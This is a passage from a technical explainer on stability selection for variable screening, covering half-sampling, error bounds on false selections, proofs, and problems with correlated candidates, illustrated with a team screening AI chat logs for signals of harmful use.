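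In this one-at-a-time case, the team could have got the same result from one test at a stricter level. Meinshausen and Bühlmann expected little gain in such a setting, and in their simulations with independent candidates, stability selection was about as good as its base selector at finding real signals without false ones. With correlated candidates it did as well or better, often much better. Whether the lasso selects one signal depends on which others are in the model, so small changes in the data can change which signals it selects. Averaging over half-samples reduces this instability in a way that no single penalty can reproduce.

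Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, measured how many half-samples are enough. They used an index of agreement between the sets of signals picked on different half-samples:

1 − (average variance of the picks) / [(q/p)(1 − q/p)].

Each signal gets a 1 for every half-sample that picked it and a 0 for every other half-sample, and its variance is the variance of these values. The index is 1 if every half-sample gives the same set of signals and about 0 if the sets agree no more than random sets would. On simulated data, the index settled after about 200 half-samples.

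It also settled after about 200 on a public dataset that relates gene activity in 71 bacterial samples to their production of riboflavin (vitamin B2), but at just above 0.2, and anything under 0.4 counts as poor. After 500 half-samples, the four most frequently picked of the 4,088 genes had frequencies of 0.606, 0.558, 0.540 and 0.532. A threshold of 0.6 would keep only the first gene, and even that one could drop out in a rerun, because the random draws give its frequency a standard error of about 0.02. Drawing more half-samples could not have resolved this, though collecting more bacterial samples might have.

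Repeated draws can't correct the labels either. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) notes that existing versions of the method assume the outcome is directly observed. In log screening, a model judge often assigns the label, and if it wrongly labels swearing as harmful, that error is present in every half-sample.

### Stability paths

Instead of deriving the penalty from q, the team can try a range of penalties and compute each signal's selection frequency at each one. A plot of this frequency against the penalty λ is the signal's stability path. The team then keeps a signal if its path reaches τ anywhere in the range.

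The choice of penalty matters less in stability selection than in a single lasso fit. Suppose a slightly lighter penalty lets 20 more uninformative signals into each fit. A single fit on the full data then makes 20 more false selections. In stability selection, the 20 extra signals differ from one half-sample to the next. Because there are about 990 uninformative signals, each one's selection frequency rises by only about 0.02, which brings almost none of them to the threshold. Real signals that were selected under the heavier penalty are still selected under the lighter one.

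This protection weakens as the penalty approaches zero. The lasso then excludes fewer signals, and Melikechi and Miller point out that many or even all signals reach the threshold. The team therefore needs a lower limit on the penalty range, which it can set through q. Nouraie and Muller criticise using the highest point on each path, because it judges every signal at its most favourable penalty. They prefer to use one penalty for all signals, the smallest at which their agreement index reaches 0.75. The index never reached that value on the riboflavin data, so they had to use a weaker rule.

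Shah and Samworth tested how much q matters on data from colon tumours. They set the lasso to select 8, 10 or 12 genes per half-sample and adjusted τ each time to keep the same error limit. With their sharpest bound and a limit of 0.5, the screen retained an average of 5.1, 4.4 and 4.1 genes respectively, and these were mostly the same genes.

Researchers agree less about τ. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report very similar results for values of τ between 0.6 and 0.9, while Melikechi and Miller cite several later studies that found the method sensitive to τ even within that range. Melikechi and Miller also argue that stability selection retains too few signals. They simulated 200 observations of 1,000 independent signals, 20 of which were real. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty found around 14 of the real signals along with more than 50 false ones. Stability selection usually selected no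 false signals but found far fewer real ones.

*Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026), a study of experiments that test many factors in few runs, reports similar losses. With five real factors among 80 and τ = 0.6, stability selection missed about 21% of the real factors, and 61% when their effects were weak. Missing that many is a serious drawback for a team looking for a rare and dangerous kind of misuse, where the real signal may well be weak.

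### The riboflavin experiment and the randomised lasso

Meinshausen and Bühlmann first demonstrated the method on a version of the riboflavin data with 115 samples. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with riboflavin production and shuffled all the others. Cross-validation, by comparison, selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

As the penalty was relaxed in an ordinary lasso fit, three of the six unshuffled genes stood out, but the other three could not be distinguished from the shuffled ones. Any penalty light enough to admit all six also admitted many shuffled genes. On the stability paths, at least four of the six stood out clearly, and the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled.

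To separate the remaining two, they added a second source of randomness. Their randomised lasso gives every signal its own penalty and draws new penalties for each fit. It minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ xᵢₖβₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|/Wₖ,

where each Wₖ is a random number between a chosen value α and 1. With α = 0.2, a signal's penalty can be up to five times the normal one. A single fit with random penalties would be useless, but over many fits they weed out a particular kind of false selection.

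Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate this with two real signals, independent of each other and equally important, and an uninformative third signal that is correlated with both. If all three have the same variance and the third has a correlation of 0.6 with each real signal, its covariance with the outcome is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, against 1 for each real signal. The third therefore looks like the best predictor, and the ordinary lasso includes it every time. Doubling its penalty halves its apparent strength to 0.6. The real signals then enter first, and once both are in the model, the third adds nothing. A real signal is much more likely to be selected even when its own penalty is high, because no other signal can fully replace it. Over many fits with randomly drawn penalties, the lasso picks the real signals almost always and the third much less often.

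On the riboflavin data with α = 0.2, all six real genes entered before any shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso with stability selection finds exactly the right signals with high probability if the real signals have large enough weights. The proof needs much weaker conditions on the correlations than the ordinary lasso does. They recommend using random penalties and half-samples together, with α between 0.2 and 0.8. A lower α excludes more uninformative signals but makes the fits less reliable.

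The riboflavin result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset with six strongly associated genes, so a log-screening team can learn little from it about weak signals. The shuffling also made the task easier, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied the same shuffle to all the other 4,082 genes, which kept the correlations among those genes but broke their correlations with the six. In logs, many uninformative candidates will be correlated with real signals.

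### When harmful conversations are rare

A random half-sample of the 5,000 conversations in the example would contain about 100 of the 200 harmful ones, give or take 14. That variation has little effect. But if the team had found only six harmful conversations, about one half-sample in nine would contain one or none, and common lasso software will not fit a model to such data.

Selection can run on half-samples with only two or three harmful conversations, but the results are mostly noise. If 1,000 uninformative keywords each appear in 10% of conversations, the chance that a given keyword appears in all three harmful conversations is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. On average, one of the keywords will do so and look like an excellent predictor. Other half-samples will favour other keywords, so few of them will reach the threshold. But they take places that real signals would otherwise have filled,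 so the screen will most likely retain nothing.

Shah and Samworth's remedy is to stratify, or split each class separately, so that every half-sample contains both classes. Their colon data had 40 tumour samples and 22 normal ones. After they set aside 12 samples for testing, 32 tumour and 18 normal samples remained, so each half-sample had 16 tumour and 9 normal samples. Without stratification, the chance of a half-sample missing a class would have been less than one in ten million, so the precaution hardly mattered there, but it matters a great deal with only six harmful conversations. The theory still holds under stratification, but the error limit then applies to repeated datasets with the same mix of classes.

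Stratifying prevents failed fits, but it doesn't add harmful conversations to a half-sample that has only three. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that when one class is rare, the information in the data grows with the number of rare cases, not the total. The error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rare cases. A team with few harmful conversations therefore gains far more from finding another 20 than from adding 20,000 harmless ones.

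Researchers who screen drug-safety reports face much the same problem. Each report lists the drugs a patient took, and the aim is to find which of many drugs are associated with a rare adverse event. Courtois, Tubert-Bitter and Ahmed (2021), in *New adaptive lasso approaches for variable selection in automated pharmacovigilance signal detection*, describe a variant of stability selection for such data and test it on the French national database. The variant draws reports with replacement and gives those that mention the event a higher chance of selection. It keeps a drug if the lasso gives it a positive weight, at some penalty, in roughly 90% of the subsamples. It did well in the paper's simulations. But Shah and Samworth warn that most of their theory doesn't apply to draws with replacement, so a team that used the variant on logs would lose the error bound.

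Nadeem and Jabri (2023), in *Stable variable ranking and selection in regularized logistic regression*, used wildfire records with up to 13 million rows and about one fire for every 500 rows without one. Each of their repeated fits used every fire and an equal number of randomly drawn rows without a fire. This balanced the data and reduced computation, but any coincidence among the fires appeared in every fit. The persistence ranking by Feldman and colleagues has the same weakness. A team with millions of harmless conversations can save the same computation more safely by discarding most of them once, at random, and then drawing stratified half-samples from the remaining data.

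### Computing cost

How long stability selection takes depends on whether there are more signals than observations. When there are more signals, the time for a lasso fit grows with the square of the number of observations. Each half-sample then takes a quarter of the time of a full fit, so 100 of them take as long as 25 full fits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that this is about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation takes. When there are more observations than signals, as in the running example, the time for a fit grows in proportion to the number of observations, and stability selection takes about 5.5 times as long as ten-fold cross-validation.

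In 2009, an ordinary processor took about ten seconds to analyse 100 half-samples from a dataset with 1,000 signals and 100 observations. Screening a log of 5,000 conversations takes longer, but the team can analyse the half-samples in parallel because none depends on another. Labelling the conversations and scoring them on 1,000 signals will usually take far longer, but the team has to do that only once, however many half-samples it draws.

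## What does the error bound promise, and why does it hold?

The error bound for stability selection limits E(V), the expected number of false selections. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)p),

where q is the average number of signals that the base selector picks on one half-sample, τ is the threshold and p is the number of candidates. If the lasso picks 28 of 1,000 candidates on each half-sample and τ is 0.9, the limit is 28² / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.98. These settings would suit the team in the running example, which accepts one false selection a week. If the team tries a range of penalties, q has to include every signal that the lasso picks anywhere in the range.

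The proof assumes three things:

- The sampling units are independent and come from the same distribution.
- The selection of uninformative signals is exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the joint distribution of the picks. In particular, every uninformative signal has the same selection probability.
- The base selector is no worse than random guessing. If 10 of the 1,000 candidates are real signals, at least 1% of its picks must be real on average.

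The last assumption is mild, but exchangeability is much harder to satisfy. It holds if the uninformative signals are independent and identically distributed, or if every pair of candidates has the same correlation, but in real logs some pairs are more strongly correlated than others. Lecture slides from ETH Zürich call it "a restrictive assumption", but also say that the assumptions are far from necessary and that the method seems to work very well in practice.

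There is some evidence that the bound holds even where exchangeability is doubtful. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took the measured variables from two genetic datasets and simulated the outcomes, so they knew which signals were real. Over 72 settings, with 20 runs of each, the number of false selections stayed close to or below their stated limit of 2.5. (Their values of q and τ give a limit of 4, so the test was stricter than the theorem.) Sturm and Sbalzarini (2025), in *Robust Variable Selection for Spatial Point Processes Observed with Noise*, simulated where events occur using 15 real measurements of terrain and soil, two of which had an effect. They too doubted that exchangeability held, but the average number of false selections was always well below their limit of 1.

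### A theorem with fewer assumptions

Shah and Samworth dropped the last two assumptions by changing what the bound counts. They call a signal low-probability if its selection probability π_k is at most some number θ. For any τ above 1/2, they proved that

E(low-probability signals retained) ≤ θ/(2τ − 1) × E(low-probability signals picked on one half-sample).

The natural choice for θ is q/p, the average selection probability over all candidates. The right-hand side is then at most q² / ((2τ − 1)p), the same number as before. The theorem holds for any base selector and any number of complementary pairs, even one.

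A retained signal counts as an error in the theorem if its selection probability is low, whether or not the signal is informative. Suppose a base selector ignores the data and always picks the first 28 columns of the table. Each of those signals has a selection probability of 1, so the screen retains all 28 every week. The theorem still holds, because none of the 28 is a low-probability signal. However, a real signal that the lasso seldom picks counts as an error if the screen retains it.

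Hofner and colleagues argue that this makes little practical difference, because a signal that the selector picks more often than average is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable when a high selection probability reflects a link with the outcome that the team would want to know about. The argument is less reassuring when the selector picks an uninformative signal only because it resembles a real one. If exchangeability holds and the selector is no worse than guessing, every uninformative signal is a low-probability signal, so the theorem again limits E(V) and the disagreement no longer matters.

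### The proof

Both theorems follow from an upper bound on the probability that the screen retains a given signal k. The argument below is Shah and Samworth's, with 50 complementary pairs.

1. Each half of a pair is a fresh dataset of half the full size, so the base selector picks signal k on it with probability π_k. The two halves have no conversation in common. If the conversations are independent, so are the two picks, and the selector picks k on both halves with probability π_k².

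2. Let F be the signal's selection frequency and G the share of pairs in which the selector picked it on both halves. Suppose F is at least 0.9, so that the selector missed k on at most 10 of the 100 half-samples. Ten misses can spoil at most 10 pairs, which leaves at least 40 of the 50 pairs with a pick on both halves. In general, write a and b for the two results in a pair, with 1 for a pick and 0 for a miss. Since (1 − a)(1 − b) is never negative, a + b ≤ 1 + ab. Averaging over the pairs gives 2F ≤ 1 + G, so F is at most (1 + G)/2. A signal with F ≥ τ must therefore have G ≥ 2τ − 1.

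3. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large: the probability that it is at least t is no more than its average divided by t. The average of G is π_k², from the first step. Hence

   P(the screen retains k) ≤ P(G ≥ 2τ − 1) ≤ π_k² / (2τ − 1).

4. Add this up over the low-probability signals. Each has π_k ≤ θ, so the sum of π_k² is at most θ times the sum of π_k, and the sum of π_k is the expected number of low-probability signals picked on one half-sample. This is Shah and Samworth's theorem.

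The original bound also starts from step 3. If the selector is no worse than guessing, the average selection probability of the uninformative signals is at most q/p. Exchangeability makes these probabilities equal, so each is at most q/p. There are at most p such signals, so the expected number of false alarms is at most p × (q/p)² / (2τ − 1). In the running example, q/p is 0.028 and its square is 0.000784. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.00098 for each signal, or 0.98 for 1,000 signals.

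The squaring in step 1 makes the bound small, and step 1 is the only step that uses independence. If the two halves contain conversations from the same account, a coincidence in one half can recur in the other, and the chance of a double pick can be higher than π_k². Shah and Samworth pointed out in a 2017 webinar that the inequality still holds if the actual average chance of a double pick replaces π_k². The team does not know that chance, so it could not calculate the bound.

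Meinshausen and Bühlmann's original proof applies to frequencies averaged over every possible half-sample. Even 15 units have 6,435 half-samples of size seven, so in practice everyone uses a random selection of them. Shah and Samworth's proof covers the 50 random pairs of half-samples that the team draws.

### Tighter bounds

The bound is often much too high. The earlier example selector, which tests signals one at a time at the 5% level, has a q of 50 when there are 1,000 independent, uninformative candidates. The table compares its expected number of false selections with the original bound and two tighter ones, for 50 pairs.

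| | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual expected number | About 2.5 | About 0.05 |
| Worst-case bound | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Unimodal bound | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| r-concave bound | 2.6 | 0.17 |

Most of the excess comes from Markov's inequality, which is exact only if G, the share of double picks, is always either 0 or exactly 2τ − 1. In Shah and Samworth's simulations, the distribution of G for a low-probability signal was instead highest at 0 and fell smoothly from there. They therefore derived versions of Markov's inequality for distributions with a more realistic shape.

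The unimodal bound assumes that the distribution of G has a single peak. For B pairs, it replaces the factor 1/(2τ − 1) with

- 1 / (2(2τ − 1 − 1/(2B))) if τ is at most 0.75, and
- 4(1 − τ + 1/(2B)) / (1 + 1/B) if τ is above 0.75.

This holds for thresholds of at least 1/2 + 1/B when q/p is small, as it is in log screening. At τ = 0.9 with 50 pairs, the factor falls from 1.25 to 0.43.

The r-concave bound also limits how slowly the tail can fall. A probability function f is r-concave, for negative r, if f raised to the power r is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. Lower values of r allow heavier tails. Shah and Samworth found that r = −1/2 suited G and r = −1/4 suited the selection frequency F. The bound has no simple formula, but they published tables and a program that computes it. Because part of the argument applies directly to F, the bound also works for thresholds below one half.

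A tighter bound lets a team use a lower threshold for the same error limit. Suppose the lasso picks 20 signals per half-sample, as in the invented example with five candidates, and the error limit is 1. The worst-case bound requires a threshold of 0.70, the unimodal bound 0.61 and the r-concave bound 0.43. With either of the first two, the team would keep the malware probe, the count of failed tool calls and the hostile-language score. With the r-concave bound, it would also keep conversation length, which had a frequency of 0.58.

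The team can't check these shape assumptions on its own data. They concern how G would vary if the whole screen were repeated on new conversations, and one screen gives only one value of G per signal. The evidence for them comes from simulations. Shah and Samworth ran several hundred settings, with linear and logistic models and correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbouring signals. In the settings they reported, the r-concave bound failed once, when the expected number of low-probability signals retained was 1.034 against a target of 1. In almost all of these settings, the screen found more than 75% of the real signals it could have found with the best possible threshold.

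Hofner and colleagues instead counted uninformative signals, which is closer to what a team cares about. Their base selector was boosting, which builds a model up in small steps. The average number of false selections exceeded the limit in 1.2% of cases under the unimodal bound and in 4.0% under the r-concave bound. The table shows that the r-concave bound has little slack at τ = 0.6, so a few failures are to be expected. Both groups warn that the r-concavity assumption may fail with many more than 50 pairs, so a team that draws extra half-samples to make its selection frequencies more stable should use the unimodal bound.

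The choice of bound matters most when data are scarce. On the colon-tumour data, with eight genes picked per half-sample and a limit of 0.1, Shah and Samworth's screen retained an average of 0.5 genes under the worst-case bound and 2.3 under the r-concave bound. At a limit of 0.5, the averages were 1.1 and 5.1. When they used the genes retained at the 0.5 limit to classify samples they had set aside, the error rate was 21.7% with the worst-case bound and 15.8% with the r-concave bound, compared with 33.3% for calling every sample a tumour. The additional genes were therefore informative, at least as a group.

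### Integrated path stability selection

Melikechi and Miller think even these bounds are too loose. With a loose bound, the team has to use a heavy penalty, and weak real signals may stand out only at lighter penalties. Their alternative, integrated path stability selection, scores each signal on its whole stability path instead of the path's highest point. At each penalty, the method converts the selection frequency F into (2F − 1)^m, or into zero if F is below one half. It then averages these values over the range of penalties and keeps the signal if the average reaches a threshold t. The quadratic version uses m = 2 and the cubic version uses m = 3.

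The second step of the proof explains the formula. Since 2F − 1 is at most G, the score is at most the average of G^m. G lies between 0 and 1 and is usually close to 0 for an uninformative signal, so G² and G³ are far smaller on average than G. For the quadratic version, the bound is

E(V) ≤ (1/t) × the average over penalties of [q²/(Bp) + (B − 1)q⁴/(Bp³)].

With q = 20, p = 1,000 and 50 pairs, the term in brackets is about 0.008, compared with 0.4 for the corresponding term in the original bound, q²/p. The team chooses only its error limit, and the method calculates t. Each signal also gets a score, measured in false selections, which is the smallest error limit at which the screen would retain it. The computing time is the same as for ordinary stability selection.

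The method retains many more signals. This table gives Melikechi and Miller's results on two cancer datasets, with τ = 0.75 for the older bounds.

| | Prostate: 125 proteins, limit 1 | Colon: 1,908 genes, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 4 | 1 |
| Unimodal bound | 4 | 2 |
| r-concave bound | 5 | 7 |
| Integrated, quadratic | 8 | 11 |
| Integrated, cubic | 10 | 16 |

Melikechi and Miller found published links to cancer for all the proteins and genes on the longest lists, but this is weak evidence because a determined search would find such links for many genes. Their simulations are more convincing. In nearly all of 24 experiments, the average number of false selections was closer to the target than with the older bounds, and the screen found more real signals.

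However, the guarantee depends on conditions that may not hold. The quadratic bound assumes that the chance of an uninformative signal being picked on all four halves of two different pairs is at most (q/p)⁴. The cubic bound makes a similar assumption about three pairs. These limits would make sense if the pairs were independent, but every pair reuses the same conversations, so a signal that matches the label by luck in one pair will probably do so in the next. Melikechi and Miller concede that the condition is unlikely to hold in general, and give high correlations between real and uninformative signals as one reason. They also report that few signals violated it in their simulations.

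The condition can fail even when the candidates are uncorrelated. Suppose the one-at-a-time selector screens 1,000 independent, uninformative candidates with q = 50, and the new method is applied at that single setting. A frequency threshold of 0.6 is equivalent to a quadratic score threshold of 0.04 or a cubic one of 0.008. The bounds are then about 1.4 and 0.17, but the expected number of false selections is about 2.5. Melikechi and Miller's simulated datasets all contained at least ten real signals, which makes the condition easier to meet because the real signals account for much of q. A team that screens every week will sometimes have a log with no real signals. The team could use the integrated scores to rank candidates for investigation, but it should rely on the older bounds for its error limit.

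### Choosing q and τ

The error limit, q and τ are linked, so the team can choose any two and calculate the third. If v is the number of false selections it will accept, the worst-case bound gives

τ = 1/2 + q² / (2pv).

With 1,000 candidates and v = 1, picking 10 signals per half-sample requires a threshold of 0.55, picking 20 requires 0.70, and picking 28 requires about 0.89. If more than 31 are picked, no threshold is high enough. The slides from ETH Zürich do the same calculation for v = 5, getting thresholds of 0.51 for 10 signals and 0.59 for 30. They recommend a fairly large q because the threshold will then shorten the list.

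Hofner and colleagues prefer to fix v and τ and calculate q as the square root of (2τ − 1)pv. For v = 1, this gives 14 signals at τ = 0.6, 22 at τ = 0.75 and 28 at τ = 0.9. They advise checking that q is large enough to include all the real signals the team thinks there might be. The selection frequencies add up to q, so at most q/τ signals can reach the threshold. With q = 28 and τ = 0.9, the screen can retain at most 31.

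It is also worth checking that some threshold can meet the limit. Hofner and colleagues compared the metabolism of cells from people with and without autism, using 57 candidates, q = 10 and a limit of 1. The threshold was 0.87 under the unimodal bound and 0.69 under the r-concave bound. They report a threshold of 1 for the worst-case bound, but even at τ = 1 that bound is 10²/57, or about 1.75, so no threshold could have met the limit under it. Four amino acids had a selection frequency of 100% and a fifth had 97%, so the fifth passed only under the shape assumptions.

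A stricter limit requires a much smaller q. To keep the probability of even one false selection below 5%, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest τ = 0.9 with q equal to the square root of 0.8 × 0.05 × p. With 1,000 candidates, that allows only six signals per half-sample, which is too few if the log contains ten real signals.

For the running example, q = 28 and τ = 0.9 is a reasonable starting point. If the team fixes the penalty instead of the number of picks, it can estimate q by adding up the selection frequencies. If more than ten signals pass, the team can investigate only the ten with the highest frequencies and its limit still holds, since shortening a list can't add false selections. The bound no longer applies if the team tries several combinations of q and τ and keeps the one with the most appealing list, because it covers only a single combination chosen in advance.

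### What the bound leaves out

The bound does not cover missed signals. A companion theorem by Shah and Samworth limits the expected number of high-probability signals that the screen fails to retain, but only for thresholds below one half, where the worst-case bound on false selections doesn't apply. A team using τ = 0.9 therefore has no guarantee about what it misses. In Hofner and colleagues' simulations, the screen found very few of the real signals when there were only 50 observations.

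The bound also limits only the average number of false selections over repeated screens, and a single week can have many more. If the limit is 0.98, Markov's inequality still allows a probability of almost 20% that a given screen makes five or more false selections.

The same bound allows a different share of false selections depending on how many real signals the log contains. Suppose the log contains ten real signals, and the screen finds each one half the time. It then retains an average of five real signals and up to 0.98 false ones, so at most about 16% of its selections over many weeks are false. If the log contains only one real signal, the averages are 0.5 real and up to 0.98 false, so up to about two-thirds of the selections could be false.

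For the same reason, the bound can't give the probability that a particular retained signal is real. The figure of 0.00098 in the proof is the chance that the screen retains a given uninformative signal. A team that reads it as the chance that a retained signal is uninformative makes the same base-rate mistake that leads people to think false alerts are rarer than they are. If the log contains one real signal, the second probability could be hundreds of times larger than the first.

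### Padding the candidate list

Because p is in the denominator, a longer list of candidates lowers the bound. If the team adds 9,000 columns of random numbers to its 1,000 signals and keeps q at 28 and τ at 0.9, the bound falls from 0.98 to 0.098, even though the team has learned nothing new about its original signals.

The lower bound is still correct if the random columns are as likely to be picked as the original uninformative signals. The random columns then take about nine-tenths of the picks that uninformative signals would have received, so fewer of the original ones are selected by luck. But weak real signals also face more competition for the 28 places, so adding the columns is much like running a stricter screen on the original list. According to slides from ETH Zürich, this trick sometimes helps in practice but misses more real signals. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also remark that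 adding noise variables often seems to help.

Padding is misleading when the added columns can never be selected. Suppose the 9,000 new candidates are keywords that never occur in the logs. Their columns contain only zeros, so the lasso never picks them and the screen retains the same signals as before, yet the formula gives a limit ten times lower. The original bound no longer applies, because the all-zero columns and the other uninformative signals have different selection probabilities. Shah and Samworth's theorem does apply, but it limits only the selection of low-probability signals, and the threshold for those, q/p, is now 0.0028. If all the original signals were uninformative, with selection probabilities of 0.028, none of them would fall below that threshold. The theorem would then limit only the number of added keywords selected, which is always zero.

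A team could easily do this by accident. Long keyword lists contain many words that no user types, and some sparse-autoencoder features may not activate in a given week's conversations. Before looking at any labels, the team should remove candidates that are constant or nearly constant and set p to the number that remain. If the team removed 400 of the 1,000 candidates, q = 28 and τ = 0.9 would give a limit of 1.63 instead of 0.98, and the team would have to reduce q to 21 to stay below 1.

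## What goes wrong when candidate signals are correlated with one another?

Many candidate signals in a log measure nearly the same thing. For example, the maximum and the average of a single classifier score rise and fall together in most conversations. Such correlations cause two opposite errors. The lasso can select different near-duplicates of a real signal on different half-samples, so none is selected often enough for the screen to retain it. The lasso can also select an uninformative signal on almost every half-sample because it resembles several real ones, so the screen retains it week after week.

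### Vote splitting

Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates are classifiers for malware requests, all about equally good. On each half-sample, the lasso first picks whichever of the ten happens to fit that half best. The other nine then add almost no explanatory power, so the lasso turns to different signals. It picks each classifier on about a tenth of the half-samples, which gives each a selection frequency near 0.1. The screen therefore retains none of them, whether τ is 0.9 or 0.6, even though the lasso picks a malware classifier every time. Shah and Samworth described this as correlated variables splitting the vote.

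Two near-duplicates are enough to cause the problem, since each then gets a selection frequency of about 0.5. A team that adds a second good classifier to its list can therefore lose the first from the final selection. A lighter penalty helps only a little. If the lasso picks three of the ten classifiers on each half-sample, their average frequency is still 0.3.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens in a small case. The outcome is

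y = bZ + X₃ + noise,

where b is slightly above 1. Nobody observes Z itself. The analyst sees X₃ and two equally good proxies, X₁ and X₂, each of which is Z plus a small measurement error. Either proxy alone predicts y better than X₃ does. Now let the base selector take the first two signals to enter the lasso. As the sample grows, the probability that X₁ enters first and X₃ second approaches one half, and so does the probability that X₂ enters first and X₃ second. The selection frequencies of the two proxies therefore tend to 0.5, while that of X₃, the weakest predictor of the three, tends to 1.

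The theorem requires the measurement error to shrink at a set rate as the sample grows. It also requires b to lie in a narrow range just above 1, because with a much larger b the lasso might select both proxies before X₃. The proof covers only two proxies, so the claim that ten proxies get a tenth each is an informal extension.

Their simulation shows the same effect under looser conditions. It had 200 observations of 100 features. Ten were proxies, each with a 0.9 correlation to a hidden variable whose coefficient was 1.5, ten were separate real signals with coefficients from 1 down to about 0.3, and 80 were noise. Stability selection ranked the proxies below many of the weaker signals and tended to leave them all out. For most model sizes, it predicted less accurately than the lasso alone. Yet over 1,000 simulated datasets, it gave the most consistent lists at most model sizes, because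 it kept choosing the same weaker signals. So a team that sees the same list every week can't conclude that the list contains the most important signal.

Vote splitting doesn't violate the bound on E(V), because its harm is in missed signals, which the bound doesn't cover.

### Stable but wrong

The second error does break the bound. It arises when an irrelevant signal overlaps with several relevant ones at once. Let S be the set of relevant signals, β_S their true weights and Σ the matrix of covariances between signals, all on a common scale. For the lasso to pick out exactly the relevant signals, every irrelevant signal k should satisfy

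|Σ_kS Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)| < 1.

This is the irrepresentable condition, which Zhao and Yu set out in 2006. The left-hand side comes from an ordinary regression that predicts signal k from the relevant signals. It is the sum of the regression coefficients, with the sign flipped for each relevant signal that lowers the outcome. This sum has to lie between −1 and 1.

The three-signal example that Meinshausen and Bühlmann used to motivate the randomised lasso fails this test. When an uninformative signal has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two independent real signals, the total is 1.2. If the correlations were 0.4, the total would be 0.8, and the lasso could leave the uninformative signal out.

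The limit is 1 because the lasso shrinks weights, which leaves part of each real signal's effect unexplained. Each real signal has a covariance c with that remainder, and any other signal must exceed c to enter the model. The uninformative signal's covariance with the remainder is 0.6c + 0.6c = 1.2c, so it enters. A different penalty changes c but not the factor of 1.2, and more data only makes the estimate of that factor more precise. Half-samples don't help either, because the correlations are much the same in every half.

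In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated 100 observations of 1,000 variables. Five variables were relevant, one of them strongly, and ten of the irrelevant variables had a total of 1.153. Over 100 half-samples, the lasso picked those ten 47% of the time on average and the four weakly relevant variables 56% of the time. A threshold low enough to keep the weakly relevant variables would therefore probably let in many of those ten.

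Collecting more data can make false selections more common. In another design from the same study, with five relevant variables and one irrelevant variable correlated with them among 1,000 candidates, stability selection retained the irrelevant variable in 16.5% of simulated datasets with 100 observations, 72.5% with 200 and 76% with 400. Larger samples made both the real effects and the variable that resembled them easier to detect.

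### What happens to the bound

In the running example, the lasso picks 28 signals per half-sample, τ is 0.9, and the nominal bound is 0.98 false selections. Suppose that ten uninformative signals fail the irrepresentable condition and that each has a selection probability of 0.95. Each is then missing from 5% of half-samples on average, so by Markov's inequality it is missing from more than 10% of them in at most half of all screens. Each therefore reaches the threshold in at least half of all screens, and E(V) is at least 5. If the selection frequencies usually stay close to 0.95, nearly all ten signals pass every week and E(V) is close to 10.

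The original theorem doesn't apply here because the uninformative signals aren't exchangeable. The ten overlapping signals fill an average of 9.5 of the 28 places. If five real signals are always selected, 13.5 places are left for the other 985 uninformative signals. Their average selection probability is about 0.014, compared with 0.95 for the ten overlapping signals.

Shah and Samworth's theorem still holds, but it covers only low-probability signals, which here are those with a selection probability of at most 0.028. If all 985 are below that level, the theorem limits the expected number retained to 0.028 × 13.5 / 0.8, or about 0.47. It doesn't cover the ten signals with a probability of 0.95. Applying the same inequality from the proof to one of them gives an upper limit of 0.95² / 0.8 = 1.13 on a probability, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

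Nouraie, Zhu and Muller also measured how often the bound fails. They used their design with one or five overlapping irrelevant variables and varied the sample size, the threshold, the number of picks and the measurement error. Stability selection exceeded the bound in 21 of 240 settings, 19 of them without measurement error. In one of these, the lasso picked the irrelevant variable on 61% of half-samples. The chance of a pick on both halves of a pair was about 0.61² = 0.37, and this one variable accounted for nearly all the false selections. The bound held in the other 219 settings, so it is loose enough that it can hold with one or a few such variables, but it can't hold with ten that are nearly always picked.

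The usefulness of such a signal depends on what the team wants from it. Suppose malware requests and failed tool calls are the real signals, and the amount of code in a conversation is correlated with both. The amount of code would predict harm if the team tested it alone, but it would add nothing once the other two were known. A monitor based on it would flag many ordinary programmers and would depend on a correlation that could change with the traffic. In one simulation by Nouraie, Zhu and Muller that added heavy noise to the test data, the stability-selection models that included the irrelevant variable had a 13% higher prediction error than those that left it out.

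The team can't check the irrepresentable condition directly, because that requires knowing which signals are relevant. But it can measure the correlations among its candidate signals without labels, and it can act on them in several ways.

### Scoring clusters of signals

The most direct remedy for vote splitting is to count votes by cluster. Faletto and Bien divide the signals into clusters and define a cluster's selection frequency as the share of half-samples on which the base selector picks at least one member. If the ten malware classifiers form one cluster, its frequency is 1, even though each classifier has a frequency of 0.1. The screen keeps every cluster whose frequency reaches τ.

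The team then has to turn a retained cluster into something it can monitor. Faletto and Bien offer three options:

- Average all the members equally, which is best when they are equally noisy.
- Weight each member by its own selection frequency. This did best in a simulation that mixed five proxies with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable and ten with a correlation of 0.5.
- Keep only the member with the highest frequency. This gives somewhat worse predictions, but a monitor then has to run one classifier instead of ten.

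Shah and Samworth's theorem also applies to clusters of signals, but because there are fewer clusters than signals, the lasso has to pick fewer of them to keep the same bound. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are 250 clusters, each made up of four summaries of one classifier score. The number of candidates in the bound falls from 1,000 to 250. If the lasso still picks from 28 different clusters per half-sample, the bound rises from 0.98 to 3.92. To bring it back to 0.98, the team has to cut the number of clusters picked to 14. This stricter limit is reasonable because four summaries of one score are not four separate candidates, but it leaves less room for weak signals.

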